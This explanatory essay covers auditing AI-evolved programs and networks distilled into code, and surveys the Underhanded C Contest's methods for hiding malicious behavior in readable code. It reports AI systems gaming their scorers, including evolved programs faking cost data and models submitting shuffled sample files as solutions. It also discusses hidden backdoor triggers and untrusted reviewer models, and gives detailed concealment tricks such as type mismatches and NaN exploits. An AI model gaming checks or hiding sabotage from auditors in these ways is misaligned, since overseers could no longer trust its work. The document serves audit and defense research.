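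AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch that Novikov, Vũ and colleagues introduced in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), works on whole files in any programming language. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues report in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) that FunSearch typically evolves 10 to 20 lines of code and needed millions of samples, while AlphaEvolve evolves up to several hundred lines and needs only thousands of samples. They tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result for most of them and improved on it for several.

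Much of this came from programs that are hard to read. In the mode that Georgiev and colleagues used most, AlphaEvolve evolves a program that searches for the answer, and they say these programs are not easy to interpret. They got readable programs by asking for a rule that works at every problem size and showing the system only small cases. For one problem in three dimensions, a second AI system derived a proof that the program's construction was correct, and a third converted the proof into a computer-checkable form. The proof in four dimensions was too hard for the third system, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

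Open versions of AlphaEvolve have followed. *CodeEvolve* (2025) matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks, and *ImprovEvolve* (2026) matches or exceeds strong commercial solvers on some geometry problems after light human adjustments. It is less clear how much the evolution itself contributes. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) gave evolution and plain repeated sampling the same token budget and removed programs that cheated. Evolution won by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons and by 23% to 28% in the other three, which all involved the same geometry problem. So on most of these tasks, nearly all of the program's quality came from what the language model had already learned.

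### Where programs match networks

Learned programs do best when the inputs are few and meaningful and an exact procedure solves the task. Rajabpour and colleagues built a maze with few walls in which an agent has to remember where it has been. Neural networks scored about 0.1 out of 1. After 21 rounds, FunSearch with an open language model wrote breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm, and scored 1.0, even on mazes with 25 times the area of the training mazes. This was a single run, and breadth-first search assumes that the agent can jump between distant cells, so the gap probably overstates the program's advantage.

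On other small tasks, a suitable network does as well or better. In Karel, a simulated robot moves around a grid. Earlier networks that received the whole grid as input failed on large grids, and learned programs did much better. Rajabpour and colleagues tested a simple network that, like the programs, received only the neighboring cells and its own last action. On grids of 100 by 100, it got perfect scores on four of five tasks, while the programs got them on two. In a parking task, programs and networks both did poorly in tight spaces, with average success rates of 16% and 18%. However, two of the 30 learned programs solved all 100 test cases, and none of the 15 networks did.

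None of these tasks takes photographs or pages of text as input, which Verma and colleagues left to future work. Recent evolved programs mostly support neural networks instead of replacing them. *Progress over Points* (2025) evolved code that trains a small language model in 172.7 seconds, compared with 175.2 seconds for the best earlier version. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to try about 2,500 designs for probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal signals. The program is readable in both cases, but the network it trains or monitors is still opaque.

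*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) comes closer to replacing a neural network, with evolved programs that predict how people and language models play rock-paper-scissors. Each program may have at most ten fitted numbers. This limit helps auditors because without it a program can contain a large table of fitted numbers and effectively become a neural network.

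### The author nobody has audited

As with formulas, a program that a language model wrote runs without the model. But the code comes from a large neural network that nobody has audited, and it lacks the guarantee of enumerative search, which can't add a line that the examples don't call for. Random mutation could add one, but it is extremely unlikely to produce a particular 64-bit reference number. A language model can write an unneeded line containing such a number in one attempt, with a sensible variable name and a reassuring comment.

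Selection does not penalize the line unless the tests happen to trigger it. If the program containing it scores well for other reasons, the system will include that program in later prompts, and the model can copy the line into new programs. FunSearch's preference for short code only weakly discourages extra lines, and AlphaEvolve's files of several hundred lines have far more room for them. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), on using AI to speed up computer systems, recommends filtering out overly long programs, which would also help an auditor.

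A skeleton should also help, because the auditor then has to check only the part that the model wrote. This works only if the software stops the model from changing the rest. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) reports that OpenEvolve, an open version of AlphaEvolve, marks the block that the model may change but does not enforce the marks when the model submits its changes as small edits. The default prompt doesn't mention the marks either. An auditor should therefore compare the whole file with the original.

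Some newer systems also train the language model that proposes programs while the search is running. According to *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026), AlphaEvolve leaves the language model's weights unchanged, whereas TTT-Discover adapts them to the problem being solved. When the weights are trained this way, any flaw in the score affects the model as well as the programs it writes.

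### Programs that exploit the scorer

Plenty of evidence shows that flawed scores produce flawed programs, even when nobody intends harm. One task in *Let the Barbarians In* was to spread work evenly over the "experts", or sub-networks, of a large model. An evolved program achieved excellent balance by giving 97% of the experts no weight. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit scorers that tested a condition, such as a function staying positive, only at selected points.

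The program for managing a language model's cache, a store of earlier results, had a fixed limit on how many entries it could keep, but the scorer didn't check that the program stayed within it. Evolution produced a program that exploited this gap while doing nothing useful, and later a second exploit. The researchers added the check, repaired the programs and reran the tests.

Selection makes such exploits spread. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* found that three of five scorers accepted programs that skipped most of the task. In the worst run of a scheduling task, the 69 best programs all used the same exploit. In a subtler case, the task was to plan data transfers between cloud regions, and the scorer calculated the cost from network data that the program itself submitted. A program could therefore make its cost appear to be a fraction of the true cost.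 Rerunning the program gave the same false result, and only a comparison with the real network exposed it. Removing one such program lowered the best score from 1.08 to 1.05, a difference too small to raise suspicion.

Training a model on the score can have the same effect. In *Frontis-MA1* (2026), models learned to write machine-learning code for tasks that come with a sample file showing the answer format. Some models shuffled that file and submitted it as their solution.

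These exploits are also hidden behavior, but they are easier to audit for than a planted trigger. An exploit has to raise the score, so an auditor can use the scorer's gaps to decide where to look, and closing a gap removes the reward for exploiting it. *Progress over Points* closes such gaps by supplying its own data and loss function (the measure of error) at run time, regardless of what the program specifies. A planted trigger doesn't depend on the scorer's gaps, so closing them doesn't remove it.

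Restricting what the model may change also helps. *Let the Barbarians In* found that exploits were more frequent and more subtle when the model could rewrite whole files than when it could make only small edits. Another defense is to have a second model review the code. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a second AI agent inspects every program that passes the tests and bars suspected cheats from becoming parents of later programs. Frontis-MA1 uses a language model to judge the code before it runs. In both systems, the reviewing model is itself an unaudited network, and it has to recognize exploits in code that another model wrote.

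## Does turning a network into a program reveal what it hides?

Verma and colleagues obtained their driving program by distillation, which means fitting a simpler model to the inputs and outputs of a trained one. An auditor might hope to learn from the simpler model what the network does, including anything it does only on rare inputs.

### Learning with a network, running the code

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that a version of this approach could keep even superhuman AI under control. In their plan, a neural network learns the task, then AI tools extract the algorithm it has learned and write it as ordinary code. People write the specification with AI help, and other AI tools search for a proof that the code meets it. The code is then used in place of the network.

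The plan uses a network for learning and a program for running. Networks learn well because a small change to a weight makes a small change to the error, so training can calculate which way to adjust every weight. Programs can't be adjusted this way because changing one character usually breaks them. This advantage no longer matters once training is over, and Tegmark and Omohundro expect equivalent code to run just as well as the network.

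The trained model could write out what it has learned as code, much like a physicist writing down a law of motion. Tegmark and Omohundro worry that only an AI of roughly human ability could do this, by which point it might be too late. Alternatively, a second AI could work out the algorithm from the first one's weights. This would automate mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal parts produce its outputs.

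People would need to trust the checker and the specification, but not the AI tools that write the code and the proof. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and a checker for the formal mathematics language Metamath takes only about 300 lines of Python.

Tegmark and Omohundro also claim that this is the only path to controllable AI. They argue that a computer has finitely many states, so a safety property that has no proof could be violated in some way that a hostile AI might find. The argument is right in principle, but the shortest proof might have to go through the cases one by one. For a program that reads a 64-bit number, that could take as long as testing every input. Failing to find a proof is therefore weak evidence that a violation exists.

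### From a recurrent network to Python

Tegmark later helped test the extraction step on a small scale. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes MIPS, which trains a network and converts it to Python without human help. MIPS uses a recurrent network, which reads a list one item at a time and carries a few numbers, called the hidden state, from one item to the next. One function computes the new state from the old state and the new item, and another computes the output from the state. To add two binary numbers, the network reads one digit of each at a time, starting with the rightmost digits.

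MIPS works in four steps:

1. It trains networks of increasing size until one gets every answer right on a batch of 65,536 test examples, then looks for the smallest that does.
2. It simplifies the weights. Many sets of weights compute the same function, so MIPS converts them to a standard form and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. It translates the hidden states into bits or whole numbers. For the adder, 10,000 recorded states form four tight clusters, which two bits can label. In other tasks, the states lie on a grid. If they are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for example, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so MIPS can read them as 1, 2, 4 and 5.
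4. The network's two functions are now lookup tables. MIPS uses symbolic regression to find a short formula for each and puts the formulas into a loop.

These are the two main lines of the resulting adder, where c and d are the next digits and b is the carry:

```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b+c+d>1
```

The first line gives 1 if an odd number of the three bits are 1, and the second carries a 1 if at least two of them are. Children learn this method for decimal numbers.

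Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks that a network had learned perfectly. MIPS produced a fully correct program for 32 of them. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, solved 30 when given example lists and three attempts at each task. MIPS alone solved 13, GPT-4 Turbo alone solved 11, and neither solved the other 19. Language models have improved so much since January 2024 that this comparison no longer shows which approach is stronger.

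MIPS failed on the rest mainly for two reasons. In some cases, noise in the network put a few wrong numbers into the lookup table. A person could still see the pattern, but MIPS needs a formula that fits the table exactly. In other cases, such as finding the most frequent number so far, the network stored information in continuous quantities that whole numbers can't represent. Size may also matter, since none of the networks that MIPS converted had more than seven numbers in its hidden state, while the largest in the benchmark had 81.

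A correct program can still be hard to read. Michaud and colleagues show two programs that correctly add up the last five numbers. One keeps the numbers in five variables and adds them. The other, made without the simplification step, starts with values such as 198 and 483 and has lines such as `next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480`.

The program for AND, which should return 1 only if both input bits are 1, is more worrying for an auditor. One line lists six alternatives, two of which apply when only one bit is 1 and earlier inputs have left the memory in a particular state. These two look like a trigger, but they are harmless because another line forces the output to 0 in those cases. A reader has to trace both lines to see this.

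Michaud and colleagues also translated the adder by hand into Dafny, a language with built-in tools for proofs, and proved that it adds any two 10-bit numbers correctly. The proof applies to the program, not to the network it came from. In this case a computer could check the network too, by running it on all 1,048,576 pairs of inputs, but few useful models have a small enough set of possible inputs for that.

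Language models use a different type of network, the transformer. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) designed a transformer that is easier to convert into a program. It performs about as well as MIPS on the tasks they share and also handles some tasks with continuous intermediate values. This helps people who can choose what to train, but an auditor usually has to take the network as the supplier delivers it.

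### Replacing parts of a language model

Researchers have replaced individual parts of ordinary language models. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) presents a software library that records the inputs and outputs of a chosen part of a network, fits formulas to them with PySR, and can then run the formulas in place of that part.

They tried it on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model with 28 layers. Each layer contains an MLP, a block that processes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. They replaced three of the 28 MLPs. Each one receives 1,536 numbers, far too many for symbolic regression, so they compressed each MLP's input to 32 numbers and its output to 8. They then fitted a formula to each of the 24 compressed outputs, which took seven to eight hours.

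They measured the drop in performance using perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens.

| Change to the three MLPs | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 10.62 |
| Compression only | 13.73 |
| Compression and formulas | 13.76 |
| MLPs bypassed | 17.59 |

Perplexity rose 30%, nearly all of it because of the compression rather than the formulas themselves. That is a large increase for replacing about a tenth of the MLPs, though the model also ran 8.3% faster. Tan and colleagues tested the result only on the same kind of text they had used to fit the formulas.

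In another experiment, Tan and colleagues fitted formulas to a small Llama model's answers to arithmetic questions. For multiplication, the automatically chosen formula was the correct product plus a term containing the sine of one of the numbers. The plain product was also on the Pareto front. The researchers take such extra terms as a sign of systematic errors in the model, but the terms could also come from fitting a few odd answers, and an auditor can't tell which from the formula alone.

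In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) replaced attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, with Python programs. For each token, a head divides its attention among the tokens it can use, for example 80% to the first token in the text and 20% to the previous one. They recorded each head's patterns on simple stories, gave a summary to the language model Claude Sonnet 4, and asked it for a program that predicts the patterns from the text alone. They collected 1,664 programs, one for each head in four models, for about $150.

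A program's score is the overlap between the predicted and actual attention, divided by the total the two cover together. If a program gives 100% to the first token in the example above, the overlap is 0.8 and the total is 1.2, for a score of 67%. The best available program averaged 69% in GPT-2 and 79% in Llama-3B, according to the main text, though an appendix gives only 61% for GPT-2. A score of 69% means that the program misplaces about 18% of the attention.

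For 96% of the heads in GPT-2, the best program was one Claude had written for a different head. The programs therefore seem to capture common patterns, such as attending to the first token, better than the details of a particular head.

When Hayes and colleagues replaced a quarter of the attention heads with programs, perplexity rose by as little as 16% on average across three models. Replacing 30% to 40% did not significantly lower scores on multiple-choice questions. But some heads matter so little that deleting them has much the same effect as replacing them. In TinyLlama, programs did no better than deletion until they replaced about a quarter of the heads. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, programs beat deletion on perplexity at every proportion tested, which is better evidence that they capture something the heads do.

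### How much agreement is enough?

Fidelity is how closely a distilled model reproduces the original on a stated set of inputs. Suppose a lender distills its loan network into a formula, and the two agree on 99.9% of a million sampled applications. An auditor should examine the 1,000 disagreements, because those are the cases the formula fails to explain.

But a trigger that occurs once in a billion ordinary applications has only about a 0.1% chance of appearing in the sample. The auditor would need about three billion applications for a 95% chance of including it. Even if the formula and the network agreed on all one million applications in the sample, the auditor could be 95% confident only that they differ on fewer than about three applications in a million, which is 3,000 times the rate of the trigger. The trigger may also be much more common among the applications that the lender later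 receives, because people who know it will use it on purpose.

Experiments have found the same weakness in models that nobody sabotaged. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) tested simplified versions of transformers on balanced brackets and code completion, and found that they matched the originals more closely on familiar data than on new kinds of input. On the new inputs, sometimes only the original was correct, and sometimes only the simplified version was. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, concludes that when a safety audit finds no mechanism for deception in a simplified model, it shows only that the simplified model doesn't contain one.

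A method that looks inside the network can still miss a trigger if it depends on samples. MIPS builds its lookup tables from recorded hidden states, so the tables could lack a state that only the trigger produces. SymTorch's compression keeps the directions in which the recorded data vary most, and a rare trigger adds almost nothing to that variation. Hayes and colleagues gave Claude only the strongest 2.5% of the attention values, from sentences unlikely to contain a trigger.

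A translation made from the weights alone avoids the sampling problem. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) shows how to convert a GPT-2-style transformer into a program with exactly the same behavior, provided that one of its operations, layer normalization, is treated as linear. If that assumption holds, any trigger in the network must also be in the program. The method often produced short programs for small models trained on simple algorithmic tasks, but a large model's program could be as hard to search as its weights.

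In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), two AI agents translated a network that plays the video game Breakout into Python. They could analyze its weights but could not run it. Both discovered that the network's moves don't depend on the bricks, even though the goal of the game is to break them. However, a language model had written this network's weights directly and had set only 4% of them, whereas training a comparable network set nearly all of its weights. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well agents could read a trained network.

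Wetzel (2024) explains in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Regression Gradients* that a classifier's exact formula is generally impossible to recover, even if a simple quantity determines its decisions. His method is designed to find that quantity instead. For the lender, it might recover how the network combines income and debt, but not the cutoff for approval.

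### Auditing the network or replacing it

A trigger that distillation misses still matters if the network stays in use. Suppose the lender's network approves anyone with the special reference number, and distillation returns a formula that ignores that number. The formula is a poor audit of the network, because an auditor who reads it could declare the network clean while the network goes on approving anyone with the number. If the lender instead replaces the network with the formula, the number has no effect, so the formula is a safe replacement, at least for this trigger.

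*Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (2021) explains a medical network with 6 million parameters by using a simple model with 50,000 that imitates it. The paper notes that someone who shares Rudin's views might prefer to drop the network and predict with the simple model.

An exact translation carries any trigger hidden in the network into the program, where an auditor may find it. If the auditor overlooks it, the program is as dangerous as the network. High fidelity is therefore essential for an audit, but it can be harmful when the program replaces the network.

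Tegmark and Omohundro plan to deploy only the code, so missing a trigger in the network does not by itself make their proposal fail. But replacing the network with code protects people only under certain conditions.

The most important condition is that no untrusted part of the network stays in use. Suppose another network reads scanned loan forms and passes the income and debt to the formula. If a small mark on the form makes that network report an income of 500 instead of 12, the formula will correctly calculate a score from a false number. The same problem arises if the lender sends difficult cases back to the original network. SymTorch left 25 of the 28 MLPs and all the attention heads in place. Hayes and colleagues replaced only the attention pattern, so the original weights still determined what information each head passed on. Neither replacement would reliably remove a trigger, because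 the trigger could be in the parts that remain.

Who distills the network also matters. A supplier could include the trigger among the samples or add a line to the finished program. An auditor can avoid this by collecting the samples and running the search independently, but if a language model writes the program, its author is again unaudited.

Distillation preserves common faults even when everyone is honest. If the network treats asthma as a sign of low risk, an accurate imitation will too.

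The program can also lose rare behavior that was correct, such as recognizing a dangerous but unusual combination of symptoms. To decide whether the program is acceptable, the buyer needs to compare its decisions with correct ones, especially on rare cases, or prove that it meets a specification, rather than only measure how often it agrees with the network.

A buyer that has those correct decisions may not need the network, since it could search for a formula directly. Distillation is worthwhile when the direct search fails. In a physics example from Tan and colleagues, a network learned to predict the motion of simulated particles. Searching the raw data did not recover the forces between the particles. When the researchers limited the network to two numbers per interaction, PySR recovered the correct form of all four force laws from those numbers. With 100 numbers and no pressure to use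 only a few, PySR missed the law for electric charges. The network made the search easier, but only because its designers had already built in much of the structure.

A lender that wants to keep its network can run the formula alongside it and have a person review every disagreement. Using the trigger on an application that the formula would refuse then raises an alarm, even if the trigger never appeared in a sample. At 99.9% agreement, a million applications would produce about 1,000 alarms unrelated to the trigger, which a small team could review. An approved application with an income of 12 would stand out. But someone selling approvals could choose customers who fall just short of the cutoff, where alarms unrelated to the trigger are probably most common.

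## How have programmers hidden malicious behavior in readable code?

An exact translation of a network into code helps an auditor only if the auditor then notices the trigger in the code. Since 2004, programmers have held contests to see who can best hide malicious behavior in code that looks innocent, which is called underhanded code. Unlike underhanded code, obfuscated code is openly hard to read, so a reviewer can reject it for that reason alone.

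### The contests

Daniel Horn ran the Obfuscated V Contest around the 2004 US presidential election. Entrants had to hide malicious behavior in readable code, and Wheeler (2020), in *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code*, found no earlier contest of this kind. Horn (2004), in *The Obfuscated V contest*, asked for a vote-counting program that reads a string of letters, with K for Kerry, B for Bush and N for Nader, and prints the totals. Entrants could write a program that always favors one candidate, or one that counts correctly except on Election Day, November 2. The judges ran the date-dependent programs on November 1 and expected a correct count. The next day they read the code and ran the program that looked most correct, which won if it miscounted.

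Scott Craver, an engineering professor at Binghamton University, took up the idea in the Underhanded C Contest, named after the programming language C. It ran from 2005 to 2009 and from 2013 to 2015. Each contest set an ordinary task and a hidden one, as in these six years:

| Year | Visible task | Hidden behavior |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Blur or resample an image | Mark each image with an invisible fingerprint |
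| 2007 | Encrypt a file with a standard cipher | Leave between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 files easy to crack |
| 2008 | Black out parts of an image | Keep those parts recoverable |
| 2013 | Count the friendship links between two users of a social network | Make the cheat's account seem close to everyone |
| 2014 | Copy messages that match a secret surveillance order | Let the user find out |
| 2015 | Check a warhead for nuclear material | Accept a fake |

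The scoring favored short, readable programs because it is harder to hide something in them. An entry also earned more points if its flaw could pass for an honest mistake once found, and if the flaw stayed inconspicuous in an editor with syntax highlighting. A misleading letter counted as much as a deep technical trick. Entrants got extra points for spite, such as a fault in an error-checking routine.

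Wheeler also lists contests for cryptographic code (2014 to 2018), for JavaScript (2015) and for Solidity, a language for financial contracts on a blockchain (2017). Many winners of the cryptography contest exploited technical weaknesses in encryption that only a specialist would recognize. In the Solidity contest, many entrants named their own variables after built-in ones, such as the one for the current time, so that readers would assume the usual meaning. Solidity's developers used the entries to improve the language's tools.

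### A detector that accepts fake warheads

In the 2015 task, two fictional countries have agreed to destroy nuclear warheads. Inspectors must confirm that each warhead contains fissile material, such as plutonium, but neither country wants to show them the measurements, which would reveal secrets about its weapons. The countries therefore agree on a program that compares the measurements with a trusted reference and prints only "yes" or "no".

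Each measurement is a gamma-ray spectrum, a list of bins that each hold the number of rays detected in one energy range. Plutonium produces peaks in particular bins, and other materials can't reproduce the whole pattern. The entrants had to write a comparison that normally works but returns "yes" for a fake under conditions that the host country can arrange.

The Swedish programmer Linus Åkesson won with 66 lines of code in three files. Åkesson (2016), in *Faking Fissile Material*, invites readers to look for the flaw before they open his explanation. The detector appears to work like this:

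1. It adds up all the bins in each spectrum. If the test total is less than the threshold times the reference total, the answer is "no". This is meant to catch a warhead that contains only a little of the right material.
2. It averages each bin with the 15 after it, takes the difference between neighboring bins, and averages again. This removes noise and the sloping background, and turns each peak into a swing above and below zero.
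3. It measures how well the two processed spectra line up, using the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if all the peaks match in position and relative size.
4. It answers "yes" if the cosine is at least the threshold.

All of these steps are reasonable, and the comparison in step 3 uses a published method for comparing spectra. The flaw is that two files define the name `float_t` differently. The file that performs steps 1, 2 and 4 includes a small header file that defines it as `double`, an 8-byte number. The file that performs step 3 includes only C's standard mathematics header, which on most machines defines `float_t` as a 4-byte number. Step 2 therefore passes on a list of 8-byte numbers, and step 3 reads them as 4-byte numbers. If either file had included both headers, the compiler would have reported the conflict.

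For a spectrum with 1,000 bins, step 3 reads 1,000 numbers of 4 bytes each. This covers only the first 500 bins, so the step misses the right half of the spectrum.

It also misreads the left half because it treats each 8-byte number as two numbers. An 8-byte number has one bit for the sign, 11 for the exponent, which sets its size, and 52 for the digits. The counts are whole numbers, and Åkesson assumes that they stay below a million, so their digits fit into the first 20 of the 52 bits. The other half of each number then contains only zeros, and step 3 reads it as 0. These extra zeros appear in both spectra and don't affect the cosine. The averaging preserves this pattern because dividing by 16, a power of two, changes only the exponent.

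The half that contains the sign, the exponent and the digits comes out as a different number. A 4-byte number has only 8 bits for its exponent, so the last three bits of the original exponent end up among the digits. This divides the exponent by eight, which is roughly the same as taking the eighth root:

| Number that step 2 produces | Number that step 3 reads |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.88 |
| 10 | 2.56 |
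| 100 | 3.39 |
| 1,000 | 4.48 |

A value 1,000 times as large therefore counts for only 2.4 times as much. Negative numbers shrink in the same way but stay negative. Step 3 can still locate the swings, and hence the peaks, but it loses nearly all information about the peaks' height.

To cheat, the host country leaves a small amount of plutonium in the fake, which keeps the peaks on the left where they should be. It then adds another radioactive material with a strong peak on the right. Step 1 reads the numbers correctly, so the added radiation brings the total up to the required level, and step 3 never reaches the bins that would reveal the fake. Åkesson shows one forged spectrum that passes at any threshold up to 0.72, which is above the 0.6 recommended in the detector's innocent-looking documentation.

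That documentation also describes a test with 1,000 artificial materials. Åkesson compared two noisy spectra of each material, then compared 1,000 pairs of different materials, and found that a threshold of 0.6 separated the two groups well. A buyer who repeated the test would probably be satisfied, because different materials chosen at random usually have peaks in different places, and the detector still checks where the peaks are.

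Åkesson also describes testing 1,000 forgeries, each made from 10% of a different real material and 90% of a random one with a strong peak on the right of its spectrum. Many of these crude forgeries failed to fool the detector. He doesn't consider this a problem for the host country, which can choose the forgery that works best or design a better one. An auditor who tried the same mixtures would have seen some pass, but would have had little reason to try them without already suspecting the right half of the spectrum.

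In *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest*, Craver (2016) praises the entry because nothing else in the code looks suspicious to a reader who misses the mismatch. Each file makes sense by itself, so to find the mismatch a reader has to compare both files with a standard header that most programmers never open. Running the program on a 32-bit Intel computer with Linux can expose the trick, though, because `float_t` has a third meaning there and the program breaks.

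The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an arms-control nonprofit, sponsored the contest that year. Its *"Underhanded C" Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies* notes that there were no standards for writing or reviewing this kind of software.

The tricks in these contests fall into four classes: exploiting how computers represent numbers, exploiting quirks of the programming language, writing incorrect logic, and relying on the environment in which the program runs. Many entries combine several of these, and Åkesson's exploits both language quirks and the representation of numbers.

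### How computers represent numbers

About a third of the more than 40 entries in 2015 used NaN ("not a number"), a special value that a computer produces when a calculation has no defined result, such as 0/0 or the square root of −1. Most calculations that involve NaN give NaN again, and checking whether NaN is smaller or larger than a number always gives "false".

Suppose someone rewrites the end of the loan program like this:

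```
if score < 30: return False
return True
```

This version makes the same decisions as the original for ordinary numbers. But if the score is NaN, the test `score < 30` is false and the program approves the loan.

The original program has a gap too. If the debt is NaN, Python evaluates `max(0, debt - 20)` as 0, because `max` keeps the first value unless the next one is larger, so the applicant loses no points for debt. If the values were reversed, as in `max(debt - 20, 0)`, the score would become NaN and the program would refuse the loan. Getting a NaN into the program may be easy, since Python converts the text "nan" to NaN when it reads a number from a form.

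In the 2015 contest, entrants usually had to produce NaN less directly. Peter Eastman's detector subtracts the normal background radiation from each bin and replaces negative results with zero. If no bin of the test object exceeds the background, only zeros remain, and the comparison divides zero by zero. The result is NaN, and the detector reports a match.

An unchecked division makes C programmers suspicious, so some entrants added checks that don't work. Michael Dunphy wrote a function that sets an error flag for invalid data, but he left out one `&` character, so the function changes only its own copy of the flag. The main program checks the original, which never changes.

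Philipp Klenze found a more realistic trigger. His detector computes the probability of each count with a standard formula whose numbers become too large for the computer to represent once a bin reaches 1,686. A cheating country could reach that count by putting a short-lived radioactive material or an X-ray device inside the fake. Most other NaN entries missed the judges' short list because they required access to the input, made the division too obvious or relied on contrived conditions.

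Stephen Dolan's entry checks its input for infinite values but still fails, because adding a small number to a very large one can have no effect. An 8-byte number has about 16 significant digits, so 10^16 + 1 gives 10^16. His program adds up the squared differences between the two spectra, then subtracts the largest one, supposedly to ignore a single faulty bin. Suppose the first bin differs by 100 million and the other 999 bins differ by 1 each. The first square is 10^16, and adding the other squares doesn't change the total. Subtracting the largest square then leaves 0, which looks like a perfect match. The formula is correct on paper, but the program's result depends on the order of the additions. If the faulty bin came last, the small squares would add up first and the result would be about 1,000. Craver considered the trigger unrealistic because the first bin has to be enormous.

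In the 2013 contest, several programs stored the number of links between two users in a single byte, which can't hold a number above 255. A chain of 256 or more fake accounts makes the count start again from zero, so a distant stranger can look like a close friend.

*2013 Winners* (Craver, 2014) describes an entry by Gaëtan Leurent that relies on the fact that a 32-bit whole number can be as low as −2,147,483,648 but only as high as 2,147,483,647. The lowest value therefore has no positive counterpart, and taking its absolute value usually returns the same negative number. Leurent's program calculates a position in a table from the absolute value of a number that depends on the username, then checks that the position isn't negative. But the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, assumes that an absolute value can't be negative and removes the check. An auditor reading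 the source code therefore sees a safety check that the running program doesn't contain. With the right username, the program writes to memory just before the table, where it stores the distance between the users.

### Quirks of the programming language

C lets a program write almost anywhere in its memory, so a small mismatch between two files can put a value in the wrong place. Alex Olson used such a mismatch to win the 2013 contest with 54 lines of code. His program checks whether moderators have disabled an account by comparing its name with the text "!!INVALID!!". The main file sets aside 4 bytes for the result, but the other file writes 8, and the extra 4 bytes overwrite the distance between the users. If the name comes before "!!INVALID!!" in alphabetical order, the comparison gives −1. Olson stores distances as negative numbers, so the program treats −1 as the closest possible link.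 A user named "!!!" therefore gets full access to everyone, even with no friends.

Natori Shin, one of two winners described in the Underhanded C Contest's *The 2005 challenge*, wrote a program that blurs an image using a square grid of weights but sets only the weights within a circle. The corners keep whatever earlier code left in memory, including the file's creation date and owner, and these leftovers slightly change the blur. Nobody can read them directly from the image, but someone who guesses them can test the guess.

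C also has macros, which replace one piece of text with another before compilation. Fredrick Oehrstroem's vote counter uses a macro to define "other" as "not Bush and not Kerry and not Nader", without parentheses around the phrase. The condition "not other" should be true for a vote for any of these three candidates. The replacement turns it into "not not Bush and not Kerry and not Nader", which is true only for Bush.

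Wheeler examined 40 programs from the Obfuscated V Contest and found that 25 use one of five tricks. Nine misuse macros, seven swap the letter l with the digit 1 or the letter O with the digit 0, and five read or write outside the memory they are supposed to use. Two hide code in what looks like a comment, and two swap `=`, which changes a value, with `==`, which compares two values.

Safer languages have quirks as well. Wheeler cites a Python program that exploits the double slash, `//`, which means division in Python but starts a comment in many other languages. Because the computer ignores comments, a reader who knows those languages may skip over code that runs.

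### Wrong logic

Some of the best entries would fail in almost any language because the procedure itself is wrong. John Meacham won in 2008, against more than 100 entries, with a 55-line program that blacks out parts of an image. The image's file format writes the brightness of each color as an ordinary number from 0 to 255, and the program replaces every digit in the chosen area with a zero.

This turns 7 into 0, 42 into 00 and 255 into 000. An image viewer reads all three as zero and displays black. But anyone who opens the file as text can count the digits and tell dark areas from bright ones. On a scanned page, black letters would have one zero where the white paper has three, so the hidden text would be readable. The Underhanded C Contest's 2008 results call the code simple, innocent, obvious and wrong.

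A single wrong constant can hide malicious behavior. For the 2014 contest, Lena Olson wrote a function that rounds the time of a user's last activity to a whole second, supposedly to hide how long the surveillance code took to run. It should round up when the fraction is above 500,000 microseconds, or half a second, but Olson wrote 5,000,000. A second has only a million microseconds, so the condition is never true, and times in the second half of each second are handled by a rule meant for exact ties, which rounds to an even number. About three-quarters of the rounded times are then even instead of half, so a user who posts the same message repeatedly can work out whether someone is copying it. The only visible sign is an extra zero. In a learned formula, where the constants come from a numerical fit, a reader might not know what the right number should be.

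Domenico Andreoli hid his 2014 attack in a part of the system that he described but didn't write out. According to the Underhanded C Contest's *Review of the 2014 Challenge*, the judge couldn't find the bug in the short, readable code. Andreoli mentions in a comment that the program saves a copy of the user's profile picture, downloaded from an address the user supplies. If the user chooses an address on a server whose traffic he can watch, he sees the download and knows that he is under surveillance.

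### Dependence on the environment

The Election Day programs in the Obfuscated V Contest count every set of votes correctly when run on November 1, so testing every possible input on that date would reveal nothing about how they behave the next day. In 2015, Craver distinguished attacks triggered by the data from those triggered by the computer's environment, such as its clock or the owner of a file.

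Stephen Oman's 2015 detector divides each count by the duration of the measurement, calculated from its start and end times. If the host country moves the clock back during the scan, the duration and the counts become negative. The detector checks that the ratio between peaks is below an upper limit, so a negative ratio always passes. Gregory Stewart's entry misbehaves after enough tests have used up its pool of memory. From then on, its answer depends only on the first bin.

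Ghislain Lemaur's code misbehaves when a log file belongs to a user with a five-digit identification number. A message then becomes slightly too long and overwrites part of a setting. This changes an exponent from 2 to just over 2, although the log still shows 2.0. Raising a negative number to a non-integer power gives NaN, and the detector then accepts the fake.

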